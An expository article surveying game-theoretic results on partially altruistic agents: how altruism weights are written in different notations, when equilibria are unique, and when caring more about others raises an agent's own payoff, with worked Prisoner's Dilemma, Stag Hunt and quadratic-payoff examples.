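# Partially altruistic objectives in AI agents: whether equilibria are unique, and whether caring more about others can help the agent that cares

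## Blended objectives, equilibria and the two questions

In game theory, a partially altruistic agent maximises its own payoff plus some fraction of the payoffs of the agents it interacts with. Edgeworth called this fraction the coefficient of effective sympathy in 1881. Milchtaich (2012) points out in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* that biologists use the same formula for relatives, with a fraction of one half for full siblings and one quarter for half-siblings. The formula can also describe an owner with shares in two competing firms, and machine-learning researchers now train agents on rewards blended this way.

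Game theorists have studied two questions about partially altruistic agents: how many equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour, their interaction has, and whether an agent that cares more about others can end up with more for itself.

### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a list of players, a set of actions open to each, and a rule that gives every player a number for every combination of actions. That number is the player's material payoff, which is what the player gets from the interaction itself, before any concern for others is included. Some authors work with costs, such as travel times, which are negative payoffs.

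*Best responses in the rice–cassava game*, part of CORE Econ's free economics textbook, gives a small example. Two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose to grow either rice or cassava. Anil's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bala grows rice | Bala grows cassava |
|---|---|---|
| Anil grows rice | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Anil grows cassava | 6, 6 | 5, 2 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, taking the others' actions as fixed. If Bala grows rice, Anil's best response is cassava (6 against 4). If Bala grows cassava, Anil's best response is rice (6 against 5). Bala's best response is rice whichever crop Anil grows. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. In this game's only Nash equilibrium, Anil grows cassava, Bala grows rice, and each gets 6.

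Nash proved that an equilibrium exists in a wide class of games, whether the players are selfish, altruistic or spiteful. For games with finitely many actions, the proof assumes that players can randomise. Some of these games have no "pure" equilibrium, which is one where no player randomises.

### The blended objective

Write $\pi_i$ for the material payoff of agent $i$. A partially altruistic agent maximises

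$$u_i = \pi_i + a \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_j$$

This is the blended objective, and the number $a$ is the altruism weight. At $a = 0$ the agent is selfish, and at $a = 1$ it values everyone else's payoff as much as its own. A negative weight is spite, meaning the agent will give up some of its own payoff to make others worse off. An agent with $a = 1/3$ gives up one unit of its own payoff if the others together gain more than three.

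The sum runs over the others' material payoffs, not their blended objectives. An altruistic Anil cares how much Bala earns, but gives no extra weight to the pleasure Bala takes in Anil's earnings. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) note in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* that versions with that kind of feedback reduce to this one under suitable technical conditions. The formula also leaves out reciprocity and any taste for equal outcomes. Milchtaich accepts that models with these features might better predict how people behave in some experiments.

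### One model in several notations

Authors write this objective in different ways, and the same number can mean quite different degrees of altruism from one paper to the next. The versions can be converted into one another because multiplying an agent's objective by a positive constant changes none of its comparisons between actions, so best responses and equilibria stay the same. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) uses this fact to convert between four models of altruism.

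Milchtaich puts weight $1-r$ on the agent's own payoff and $r$ on the total of everyone's payoffs. The total already contains the agent's own payoff once, so

$$(1-r)\pi_i + r\Big(\pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_j\Big) = \pi_i + r\sum_{j \neq i} \pi_j$$

and $a = r$ with no rescaling at all.

Other authors put weight $1-w$ on the agent itself and $w$ on the other agent. Dividing by $1-w$ changes these weights to $1$ and $a = w/(1-w)$. An agent with $w = 1/2$ cares equally about both, and one with a higher $w$ cares more about the other agent than about itself.

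A third version comes from Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward and splits the rest equally among the other $n-1$. If all of them do so, agent $i$ ends up with

$$s\,\pi_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\pi_j$$

and dividing by $s$ gives $a = (1-s)/((n-1)s)$. An agent that keeps everything has $a = 0$. If everyone keeps only $1/n$, then $a = 1$ and each agent in effect maximises the team's total.

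The table shows a single altruism weight, $a = 1/3$, in each notation. The last row uses Apt and Schäfer's form, in which the agent adds a multiple of the total payoff to its own full payoff.

| What the agent maximises | Conversion | Value that matches $a = 1/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1-r)$ × own + $r$ × total | $a = r$ | $r = 1/3$ |
| $(1-w)$ × own + $w$ × others | $a = w/(1-w)$ | $w = 1/4$ |
| $s$ × own + $(1-s)/(n-1)$ × others | $a = (1-s)/((n-1)s)$ | $s = 3/4$ for two agents, $3/7$ for five |
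| own + $\alpha$ × total | $a = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$ | $\alpha = 1/2$ |

It's also easy to make mistakes when converting a reported value back to $a$, because the result depends on the formula and sometimes on the number of agents. A reported value of 0.5 means $a = 0.5$ in the first row, $a = 1$ in the second and $a = 1/3$ in the last. In the third row it means $a = 1$ for two agents but $a = 1/4$ for five. When Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained reinforcement learning agents on the share formula, they used ratios of own reward kept to co-player's reward received from 20:1 to 1:1, or $a = 0.05$ to $a = 1$.

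### How many equilibria, and who gains

If each agent in a game has a fixed altruism weight and maximises its blended objective, does the game have no equilibria, one or several?

The answer can be "none" at almost every weight. In Matching Pennies two players each show heads or tails, and one wins exactly what the other loses. Since the other's payoff is always minus one's own, the blended objective is just $(1-a)$ times the agent's own payoff. For any $a$ below 1 that is the same game on a smaller or larger scale, and it has no pure equilibrium. (At $a = 1$ exactly, both agents are indifferent to everything and every outcome is an equilibrium.)

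In other games the number of equilibria depends on the weight. Apt and Schäfer give an example in which two players choose C or D. Both get 2 if both choose C, and both get 1 if both choose D. If only the first player chooses D, the first gets 3 and the second gets 0. If only the second chooses D, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. Selfish players have no pure equilibrium here, because one of them always wants to switch. Switching from (C, C) raises the first player's payoff by 1 and lowers the second player's by 2, so the first player no longer wants to switch once $a$ exceeds $1/2$, and (C, C) becomes the only equilibrium. More altruism can also add equilibria, as it does in the farmers' game once Bala's weight passes one half.

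The question about gain is whether an agent's material payoff in equilibrium rises when its altruism weight rises. This has two versions with different answers:

- In a unilateral increase, one agent's weight rises and the others' weights stay fixed.
- In a common increase, every agent's weight rises by the same amount.

When all agents raise their weights on others together, each gives more consideration and also receives more. An agent that raises its weight alone receives more only if the others respond in a way that suits it. Results about common increases therefore can't show whether altruism benefits the individual. Milchtaich, whose model has a single weight for the whole group, warns that it is unsuitable for studying how individuals' attitudes affect their own success. Chen and colleagues give each agent its own weight, which allows for both cases. When a game has several equilibria,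 one also has to choose which to compare. Milchtaich mostly follows one equilibrium continuously as the weight changes.

The conversion from the share formula to $a$ assumed that every agent gives away part of its reward. If only one agent does, its own objective becomes $s$ times its payoff, so it acts as selfishly as before. The recipients' objectives do change, because each now has a stake of $(1-s)/(n-1)$ in the giver's payoff. Willis and colleagues observe that such a transfer can leave the giver better off overall if it changes the recipients' behaviour enough. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence that a unilateral increase in altruism benefits the agent, because the giver hasn't become more altruistic.

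### Why the blended objective cannot measure the gain

Although an agent maximises its blended objective, that objective is a poor measure of its gain, because changing the weight can change it even if nobody acts differently. In the farmers' equilibrium each gets 6. Raising both weights from 0 to $1/3$ increases Anil's blended objective from 6 to $6 + 1/3 \times 6 = 8$, though both farmers grow the same crops for the same money. If we write the same preferences with $w = 1/4$ instead, the objective is $0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 6 = 6$, so whether Anil gains would depend on the notation.

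The blended objective can also rise while the agent's material payoff falls. In another game from the same textbook, described in CORE Econ's *Social preferences*, the farmers choose between a pesticide that harms the neighbour's crop and a method that doesn't. If both use the pesticide, each gets 2. If only Anil refrains, he gets 1 and Bala gets 4. Suppose Bala is selfish and uses the pesticide regardless. A selfish Anil uses it too and gets 2. With $a = 3/4$, Anil refrains, because $1 + 0.75 \times 4 = 4$ is more than $2 + 0.75 \times 2 = 3.5$. His objective is then 4, compared with 2 when he was selfish, but his material payoff has fallen from 2 to 1.

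Milchtaich uses the modified payoffs to predict what agents will do, then compares the outcomes by their material payoffs. Chen and colleagues likewise judge outcomes by the original costs, not by the costs as altruistic players perceive them.

### Complements, substitutes and a test for uniqueness

Whether an agent benefits from unilaterally becoming more altruistic depends heavily on how the others react. Suppose a selfish agent is in equilibrium and can adjust its action by small amounts. Its action already maximizes its own payoff given what the others do, so a slight change barely lowers that payoff. If a little altruism shifts its action, most of the effect on its own payoff comes from the others' responses.

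*Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), a working paper on firms that compete in more than one market, sorts these responses into two kinds. Actions are strategic complements when one agent doing more raises the other's return to doing more, so the other wants to do more too. They are strategic substitutes when one agent doing more makes the other want to do less. When firms set prices under linear demand, their prices are strategic complements. Cachon and Netessine (2012) give an example of substitutes in *Game Theory in Supply Chain Analysis*, in which two shops stock the same product. Customers who find one shop sold out try the other, so when one shop stocks more, the other expects fewer of these customers and wants to stock less.

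The slope of the best response says how far an agent's best action moves when the other's action moves by one unit. For an agent with action $x_i$ facing another with action $x_j$, it is

$$\text{slope} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 u_i / \partial x_i \partial x_j}{\partial^2 u_i / \partial x_i^2}$$

The denominator is negative at a proper maximum, so the slope has the same sign as the derivative in the numerator, which is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. For a partially altruistic agent, both derivatives are taken of the blended objective, so each includes $a$ times the matching derivative of the other's payoff. Changing the weight can therefore make the best response steeper or flatter, or even turn complements into substitutes.

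The slope also provides a test for uniqueness. Suppose each of two agents has a single best response to whatever the other does, and that this response always moves by less than the other's action does. Then the game can't have two equilibria. Imagine that it did, and compare them. Agent 1's two actions must lie closer together than agent 2's, because agent 1 responds less than one for one. By the same reasoning agent 2's two actions must lie closer together than agent 1's. Both can't be true. (If one agent's actions coincide, so do the other's, and there was only one equilibrium to begin with.)

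For example, suppose each agent does 3 units plus half of what the other does. If they start from zero and keep responding to each other, their actions go from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching the equilibrium at 6. The distance to 6 halves at every step, so the equilibrium is also stable, meaning that both agents have reason to return after a small departure. Mathematicians call a best-response rule that shrinks distances like this a contraction, and *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (2026) uses one to prove uniqueness in a network of consumers.

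This condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Suppose agent 1's best response is twice agent 2's action, and agent 2's is 2 plus a quarter of agent 1's action. Agent 1's best response has a slope of two, so the condition fails, but the two best-response lines cross only once, where agent 1 does 8 and agent 2 does 4. Cachon and Netessine give a weaker condition that covers this case: the product of the two slopes must be below one at every equilibrium. Here the product is one half. Showing that a game has several equilibria therefore takes more than showing that it fails the first condition.

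With more than two agents, the equilibrium is unique if the sizes of each agent's responses to the others add up to less than one. This version of the test gets harder to pass as the group grows. Six agents who all respond equally to one another pass only if each slope is smaller than one fifth in size. In *A variational inequality framework for network games*, Parise and Ozdaglar (2017) derive several conditions for large groups from the pattern of who affects whom.

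None of this helps when agents choose between two separate options, as the farmers do. Their best responses jump from one option to the other, so there is no slope to measure, and one has to find the equilibria by checking each cell of the table.

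## Two-action games: an exam and the Prisoner's Dilemma

### The exam game

Altruism can create a bad equilibrium in a game that has only good ones when the agents are selfish. Corts (2006) makes this point in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*. In an invented example, two students each decide whether to study for an exam. Student 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Student 2 studies | Student 2 doesn't study |
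|---|---|---|
| Student 1 studies | 2, 2 | 2, −4 |
| Student 1 doesn't study | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

A student who studies gets 2 whatever the other does, and a student who doesn't study gets 0 or −4. Studying is therefore a dominant strategy for a selfish student, meaning it's the best response to anything the other might do. The only equilibrium is for both to study, which also gives the highest total.

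Suppose both students have altruism weight $a$. If the other student studies, studying is still the best response, because $2 + 2a$ is more than $-4 + 2a$ at any weight. If the other student doesn't study, studying earns 2 but lowers the other's payoff from 0 to −4, so the blended objective is $2 - 4a$ for studying and 0 for not studying. Once $a$ exceeds $1/2$, each student prefers not to study if the other isn't studying, and "neither studies" becomes a second equilibrium in which both get 0.

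Both students prefer the equilibrium in which they study, but neither wants to switch alone. In Corts's terms, altruism has created a coordination problem that selfish agents didn't have.

How likely the students are to get stuck depends on what they expect of each other. If a student thinks the other will study with probability $q$, studying is the best response when

$$6q + (1-q)(2-4a) \geq 0, \quad\text{or}\quad q \geq \frac{2a-1}{2a+2}$$

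At $a = 1$ this is one quarter, so even fully altruistic students will study unless they are more than 75% sure the other won't. The bad equilibrium is therefore fairly fragile between strangers, though two students who have never seen each other study might well be that sure.

The outcome also changes only if both students are altruistic. If only one student's weight rises, the selfish student studies regardless, the altruist's best response is to study too, and neither student's payoff changes.

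### Two thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $R$, and if both defect, each gets $P$. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets $S$ and the defector gets $T$. The payoffs satisfy $T > R > P > S$, so a selfish agent defects whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated.

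An agent with weight $a$ facing a cooperator gets a blended objective of $R + aR$ from cooperating and $T + aS$ from defecting. Cooperation is a best response when

$$a \geq \frac{T-R}{R-S}$$

Against a defector, the agent compares $S + aT$ with $P + aP$, and cooperation is a best response when

$$a \geq \frac{P-S}{T-P}$$

Each threshold is the payoff the agent loses by cooperating divided by the payoff the other agent gains. In the pesticide game of the previous section, for example, if Bala sprays, Anil loses 1 by refraining and Bala gains 2. The threshold is therefore $1/2$, which is why Anil refrained at $a = 3/4$.

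Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the same two thresholds and describes $T-R$ as the greed in the game and $P-S$ as the fear. Greed is what an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear is what it loses by cooperating with a defector. The larger of the two determines which threshold is higher, because

$$(T-R)(T-P) - (P-S)(R-S) = (T-S)\big[(T-R)-(P-S)\big]$$

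If greed is larger than fear, an agent needs more altruism to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. At weights between these two thresholds, each agent's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does, so cooperation is a strategic substitute. If fear is larger, the best response between the thresholds is to do the same as the other agent, so cooperation is a strategic complement.

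The table shows this for one game of each kind, with the same weight for both agents. It leaves out the exact thresholds, where agents are indifferent.

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Altruism weight | Pure equilibria | Material payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | below 1/4 | both defect | 1 each |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | between 1/4 and 2/3 | either one cooperates alone | 0 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector |
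| 5, 3, 1, 0 | above 2/3 | both cooperate | 3 each |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | below 1/3 | both defect | 2 each |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | between 1/3 and 1 | both cooperate, or both defect | 3 each, or 2 each |

In the first game, increasing both agents' weights from 0 to $1/2$ raises the total payoff from 2 to 5, but one agent gets all 5 and the other's payoff falls from 1 to 0. The game is symmetric and the agents have equal weights, so nothing in the game determines which of them loses.

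In the second game, raising both agents' altruism weight $a$ to $1/2$ can't make them worse off, but it may not help, since mutual defection is still an equilibrium. At that weight, an agent cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least $2/3$ likely to cooperate. At $a = 3/4$, a probability of $2/7$ is enough. More altruism therefore makes cooperation easier to reach even at weights well below those that rule out defection.

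Hashidate compares the theory with an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, who set $T = 7$, $P = 2$ and $S = 1$ and varied $R$. Cooperation rates were 23%, 34%, 51% and 60% for $R = 3$, 4, 5 and 6. Over this range, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator falls from 2 to $1/5$, while the threshold for cooperating with a defector stays at $1/5$. The pattern fits the theory, but it isn't strong evidence for this objective, because a higher $R$ also makes cooperation more attractive to people who reciprocate or dislike unequal outcomes.

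The thresholds also depend on adding payoffs linearly. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026), agents add the logarithms of payoffs instead, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when $a \geq (\log T - \log R)/(\log R - \log S)$. Adding 1 to every payoff in the second game, so that the logarithms exist, gives a threshold of about 0.16, compared with $1/3$ in the linear version. As in the linear version, the condition doesn't rule out mutual defection.

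### When only one agent becomes more altruistic

Suppose one agent's weight rises while the other agent stays selfish. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent keeps defecting because defection is its dominant strategy. The altruist then gets $P$ if it defects and the lower payoff $S$ if it cooperates, so a higher weight never increases its material payoff. In the first game, any weight above $1/4$ lowers that payoff from 1 to 0. In the second, weights below 1 leave it at 2 because the altruist still defects.

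Caring more can help an agent if its opponent is already somewhat altruistic. In the second game, an opponent with weight $1/2$ cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. A selfish agent can't benefit from this because it would defect against a cooperator, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives both agents 2. If the agent's weight also rises to $1/2$, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium and the agent can get 3. The gain isn't guaranteed, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. With a weight above 1, the agent would cooperate whatever the opponent did, so the opponent would cooperate too, and both would be certain to get 3.

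In the first game the same opponent does the reverse, cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators. A selfish agent defects and gets 5. If the agent's weight rises above $2/3$, it cooperates whatever the opponent does, so the opponent defects and the agent gets 0.

The first game does have an equilibrium in which a unilateral increase helps, but I wouldn't put much weight on it.

In the mixed equilibrium, both agents randomise. With both weights at $1/2$, each cooperates with probability $2/3$ and gets about 2.56 on average. If one agent's weight rises to 0.6, the other must cooperate with probability $7/8$ to keep that agent indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the more altruistic agent's average payoff rises to 3.25. But this equilibrium is unstable, because if either agent cooperates slightly more often than it requires, the other prefers to always defect,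 and they end up in an equilibrium where one cooperates and the other defects.

Even a selfish opponent can respond to altruism by cooperating in the Stag Hunt, where $R > T$. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) studies this game with $R = 3$, $P = 1$, $S = 0$ and a range of values for $T$. At $T = 2.5$, two selfish agents can end up in mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each. An agent with a weight above $2/3$ cooperates whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner then prefers 3 from cooperating to 2.5 from defecting. The altruist's payoff rises from 1 to 3, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. In the paper's evolutionary model, the population playing this game ends up consisting entirely of agents altruistic enough to cooperate with anyone.

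### Full altruism and partial altruism

When both agents are fully altruistic ($a = 1$), both maximise the total payoff. Neither can improve on the outcome with the highest total, so that outcome is always an equilibrium, and the best one.

For symmetric two-by-two games, the other equilibria depend on how $T+S$, the total when the agents act differently, compares with $2R$ and $2P$:

- If $T+S$ lies between $2R$ and $2P$, full altruists have a single equilibrium, at the better of the two symmetric outcomes. The game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 is an example, with totals of 6, 5 and 2.
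- If $T+S$ is higher than both, there are two lopsided pure equilibria. Both maximise the total, but the agents have to settle who takes which role.
- If $T+S$ is lower than both, the two symmetric outcomes are both equilibria, and one is usually worse. The exam game is an example, with totals of 4 if both study, −2 if one does and 0 if neither does.

If the total payoff is lowest when the two players choose different actions, full altruists also have an equilibrium in which they randomise, and its payoffs can be even lower. In the exam game, each student studies with probability $1/4$ and gets −0.25 on average. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) find the same effect in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, which studies a large population of selfish agents and agents who act to raise total welfare. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 22, 21, 20 and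 1, selfish agents all defect and get 20. Once altruists make up at least 47% of the population, there is an equilibrium in which 47% of agents cooperate and average welfare is 20% lower than when everyone defects.

Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can lower welfare in such games only if welfare is a convex function of the share who cooperate, which here means $R+P > T+S$. Their 20% figure is a worst case. The equilibrium is exactly where welfare is lowest, so if slightly more agents cooperated, every altruist would want to cooperate too.

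Corts also warns that agents who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, can have a lower total payoff than selfish agents, even at their best equilibrium. In this invented example, Ann decides whether to give Ben a spare pump, and Ben decides whether to draw water lightly or heavily from a well they share. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben draws lightly | Ben draws heavily |
|---|---|---|
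| Ann keeps the pump | 8, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Ann gives Ben the pump | 7, 8 | 0, 11 |

If both are selfish, Ann keeps the pump, Ben draws lightly, and the total is 12. At $a = 1/3$, Ann gives the pump away, because she loses 1 and Ben gains at least 4. Once Ben has the pump, he gains 3 by drawing heavily, and Ann loses 7. One third of 7 is less than 3, so Ben draws heavily. This is the only equilibrium. The total falls to 11, and Ann gets none of it.

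The problem occurs for weights between $1/4$ and $3/7$, where Ann is altruistic enough to be generous but Ben isn't altruistic enough to draw lightly. Above $3/7$, Ben draws lightly and the total rises to 15, but Ann still gets only 7, less than the 8 she got when both were selfish.

The asymmetry matters because in a symmetric two-by-two game whose players have the same altruism weight, between 0 and 1, the best pure equilibrium never has a lower total payoff than the best pure equilibrium between selfish players. An altruist leaves a selfish equilibrium only if the other player gains more than the altruist loses, which raises the total. If the other player then changes its action too, the symmetry of the payoffs ensures that both end up better off than at the selfish equilibrium.

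### Agents that care only about each other

*Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare* (Haller, 2024) studies agents who give their own payoffs no weight, which is the limit of the blended objective as $a$ grows without bound. In a two-player Berge equilibrium, each player's action maximises the other's payoff, given the other's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such agents always cooperate, and both do better than selfish agents would.

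Swapping the two players' payoffs in every cell turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game where the opposite happens. Haller describes a couple with one ticket to a sold-out concert. Each partner chooses to go out or stay in. If both go out, they have dinner together and get 4 each. If both stay in, they get 3 each. If only one goes out, that partner attends the concert and gets 8, while the other stays home alone and gets 2.

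Two selfish partners both go out and get 4 each. Two partners who care only about each other both stay home, each hoping to leave the ticket to the other, and get 3 each. If Jake is selfish and Jane is perfectly altruistic, he goes to the concert and she stays home. Jane's objective is then 8, because it equals Jake's payoff, but her own material payoff is 2, compared with the 4 she would get if she were selfish.

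The couple lose out because they care too little about themselves. With the blended objective, staying in becomes a best response at $a = 1/2$ if the partner goes out, but not until $a = 5$ if the partner stays in. For any weight between those values, exactly one partner goes to the concert in each pure equilibrium, and the total is 10, the highest available. Haller's example is therefore no evidence that weights between 0 and 1 lower the total in this game, though the partner who stays home still does worse than under selfishness.

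Haller also reports that there are twelve kinds of symmetric two-by-two games in which players strictly rank all four outcomes. Only two of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and its payoff-swapped counterpart, have a unique equilibrium when players are selfish and a different unique equilibrium when players care only about each other. Mutual concern helps both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma but hurts both in its counterpart. In the payoff-swapped Stag Hunt, it adds a worse equilibrium to a good one, much as altruism does in the exam game.

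Caring only about others also makes it harder to design rules for a group. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) consider a planner who doesn't know people's preferences and wants a game whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly the socially desired ones, whatever those preferences are. If people play Berge equilibria and may rank the options in any strict order, the planner can guarantee efficient outcomes only by always choosing one fixed person's favourite. With three or more selfish players, the planner can guarantee efficient outcomes without such a dictator. The theorem relies on players supporting one another without regard to their own payoffs, so it doesn't directly apply to agents who still give their own payoffs some weight.

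## A two-player game with quadratic payoffs

In the Stag Hunt, a selfish partner rewards an altruist by switching from one action to another. A selfish partner can also reward altruism when both agents choose how much of something to do, though the reward is usually smaller and too much altruism wipes it out. The standard example comes from Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*

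### The game and its equilibrium

Player 1 chooses an amount $x$ and player 2 chooses an amount $y$, neither of which can be negative. Their material payoffs are

$$\pi_1 = x(ky + m - x), \qquad \pi_2 = y(kx + m - y)$$

The positive number $m$ only sets the scale. The number $k$ determines how each player's action affects the other, and can be positive or negative.

鵜野 gives several interpretations of these formulas in *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a Japanese review of the paper. If $x$ and $y$ are efforts, player 1 produces $x(ky+m)$ at a cost of $x^2$, and each player's effort makes the other's more productive if $k$ is positive and less productive if $k$ is negative. The payoffs can also be the profits of two firms with no production costs. If the firms set prices, $x$ is firm 1's price, $ky+m-x$ is the number of units it sells, and $k$ is between 0 and 1. If they set quantities, $x$ is firm 1's output,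 $ky+m-x$ is the price it gets, and $k$ is between −1 and 0.

A player 1 with altruism weight $a_1$ maximises $\pi_1 + a_1\pi_2$. Raising $x$ slightly changes this objective at the rate $ky + m - 2x + a_1ky$. Setting the rate to zero gives the best response:

$$x = \frac{m + k(1+a_1)y}{2}$$

Player 1's best response has slope $k(1+a_1)/2$, so the actions are strategic complements when $k$ is positive and substitutes when $k$ is negative. Raising $a_1$ makes the slope steeper in both cases, because player 1 then gives more weight to its effect on the other player's payoff.

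Bester and Güth assume that $k$ is between −1 and 1 and that weights are between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the slopes are always smaller than one in size, so there is exactly one equilibrium. Solving the two best responses together gives

$$x^* = \frac{m\,(2 + k(1+a_1))}{4 - k^2(1+a_1)(1+a_2)}, \qquad y^* = \frac{m\,(2 + k(1+a_2))}{4 - k^2(1+a_1)(1+a_2)}$$

The best-response condition also implies that $ky + m - x = x - a_1ky$, so player 1's material payoff in equilibrium is $x^*(x^* - a_1ky^*)$. If player 2 is selfish, this becomes

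$$\pi_1 = m^2\,\frac{(2+k+ka_1)\,(2+k-k(1+k)a_1)}{(4-k^2(1+a_1))^2}$$

All the examples below use $m = 1$.

### A small gain from a little altruism

With $k = 0.5$ and a selfish partner, player 1's payoff simplifies to $(10+2a_1)(10-3a_1)/(15-a_1)^2$. The table gives the equilibrium at four values of player 1's weight.

| Player 1's weight | Player 1's effort | Partner's effort | Player 1's payoff | Partner's payoff |
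|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 0.26 | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| 0.52 | 0.762 | 0.690 | 0.444 | 0.477 |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.429 | 0.510 |

As player 1 becomes more altruistic, its payoff rises to a peak at a weight of $5/19$ (about 0.26), then falls back to the selfish level at $15/29$ (about 0.52). Beyond that point, player 1 does worse than if it were selfish. The partner's payoff rises throughout, and at player 1's peak the partner has gained about eight times as much as player 1.

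Player 1 gains because the partner knows player 1's weight and expects more effort from it. That extra effort makes the partner's effort more productive, so the partner works harder out of pure self-interest. If the partner couldn't see the weight, it would have no reason to respond, and player 1 would only lose. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* describes the same mechanism for two-action games, where agents change their opponents' behaviour by changing how they themselves value the outcomes.

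At the peak, player 1's effort is 0.048 higher than when player 1 was selfish. If the partner's effort had stayed at 0.667, this increase would have lowered player 1's payoff by about 0.0023, because player 1 would have been working harder than is best for its own payoff. But the partner's effort rises by 0.012, which adds about 0.0043 to player 1's payoff, for a net gain of 0.002.

*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) calls these the direct and indirect effects of a player's preferences. The direct loss from a small weight is negligible, but it grows roughly with the square of the change in effort, while the partner's response grows only in proportion to that change, so the loss eventually exceeds the gain from that response.

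One can also find the peak by comparing the two effects of a little more effort. An altruist is already working past the point that is best for itself, so a small increase in $x$ directly lowers its material payoff at the rate $a_1ky$. The same increase makes the partner raise $y$ at a rate equal to the slope of the partner's best response, and each unit of $y$ is worth $kx$ to player 1. The two effects balance when

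$$a_1 = (\text{slope of the partner's best response}) \times \frac{x}{y}$$

Here the selfish partner's slope is 0.25 and $x/y$ is about 1.05, which gives 0.26 again. Player 1's best weight depends mainly on how strongly its partner responds.

A gain of 0.002 on a payoff of 0.444 is less than half a percent. For other values of $k$, the largest proportional gain available against a selfish partner works out at

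$$\frac{k^4}{16 - 8k^2}$$

At $k = 0.9$ this is about 7%, and it stays below 12.5% for any $k$ below 1. So an agent can benefit from caring about a selfish partner in this game, but the benefit is tiny unless the two players' actions are very strongly linked.

If the players are firms setting prices, a firm that gives some weight to its rival's profit raises its price, and the selfish rival raises its own in response. Both firms earn more, but their customers pay higher prices. The payoffs in the table cover only the two players, so a gain for both isn't necessarily a gain for everyone affected.

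### When the partner takes advantage

With $k = -0.5$, each player's action harms the other, and the partner's response works against the altruist. Two selfish players each choose an action of 0.4 and get a payoff of 0.160. If player 1's weight rises to 1 while player 2 stays selfish, player 1 reduces its action to 0.286 to spare its partner. The partner is then harmed less and increases its own action to 0.429. Player 1's payoff falls to 0.143 and the partner's rises to 0.184. Player 1 loses from any increase in its own weight, however small.

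Both players nevertheless do better if they become altruistic together. When both have the same weight $a$, each does $1/(2-k(1+a))$ and gets $(1-ak)$ times the square of that amount. Raising both weights from 0 to 1 lowers each player's action from 0.4 to 0.333 and raises each payoff from 0.160 to 0.167. (In general, as Milchtaich shows, whether a common increase helps depends on the stability of the equilibrium.)

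Suppose, then, that each player could choose its weight before playing, with 0 and 1 as the only options. The choice would have these material payoffs for $k = -0.5$, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 has weight 0 | Player 2 has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 has weight 0 | 0.160, 0.160 | 0.184, 0.143 |
| Player 1 has weight 1 | 0.143, 0.184 | 0.167, 0.167 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which choosing weight 0 amounts to defecting. Altruism changes how players behave in the original game, but they face the same kind of problem when they choose how altruistic to be.

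A choice between only the weights 0 and 1 is also a Prisoner's Dilemma at $k = 0.5$, with payoffs of 0.510, 0.500, 0.444 and 0.429. But at this $k$, a moderate weight is better than either extreme. If the options are 0 and $1/3$, choosing $1/3$ raises a player's own payoff from 0.444 to 0.446 against a selfish partner and from 0.465 to 0.469 against a partner with weight $1/3$, so each player prefers $1/3$ on purely selfish grounds.

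People don't usually choose their own preferences, but the calculation also applies to someone who picks an agent to act for them, such as an owner setting a manager's incentives. The idea that a player can gain from maximising something other than its own payoff goes back to Schelling's 1960 work on commitment, according to Heifetz and colleagues.

### Why complements matter

In Bester and Güth's game, the sign of $k$ determines both whether the players help or harm each other and whether their actions are complements or substitutes. In other games, one doesn't always determine the other, and whether a little altruism benefits the altruist depends on whether the actions are complements or substitutes.

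Suppose two groups are sitting at neighbouring restaurant tables. Each group's noise bothers the other, but their noise levels are complements, because the louder one group talks, the louder the other has to talk to hear itself. If one group lowers its voice because it cares about the other, the other becomes quieter too, so the considerate group benefits.

Heifetz and colleagues give a sign rule that covers such cases. Starting from selfishness, the effect of a small weight on a player's own payoff has the sign of

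$$\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial y} \times \frac{\partial^2 \pi_1}{\partial x\,\partial y} \times \frac{\partial \pi_2}{\partial x}$$

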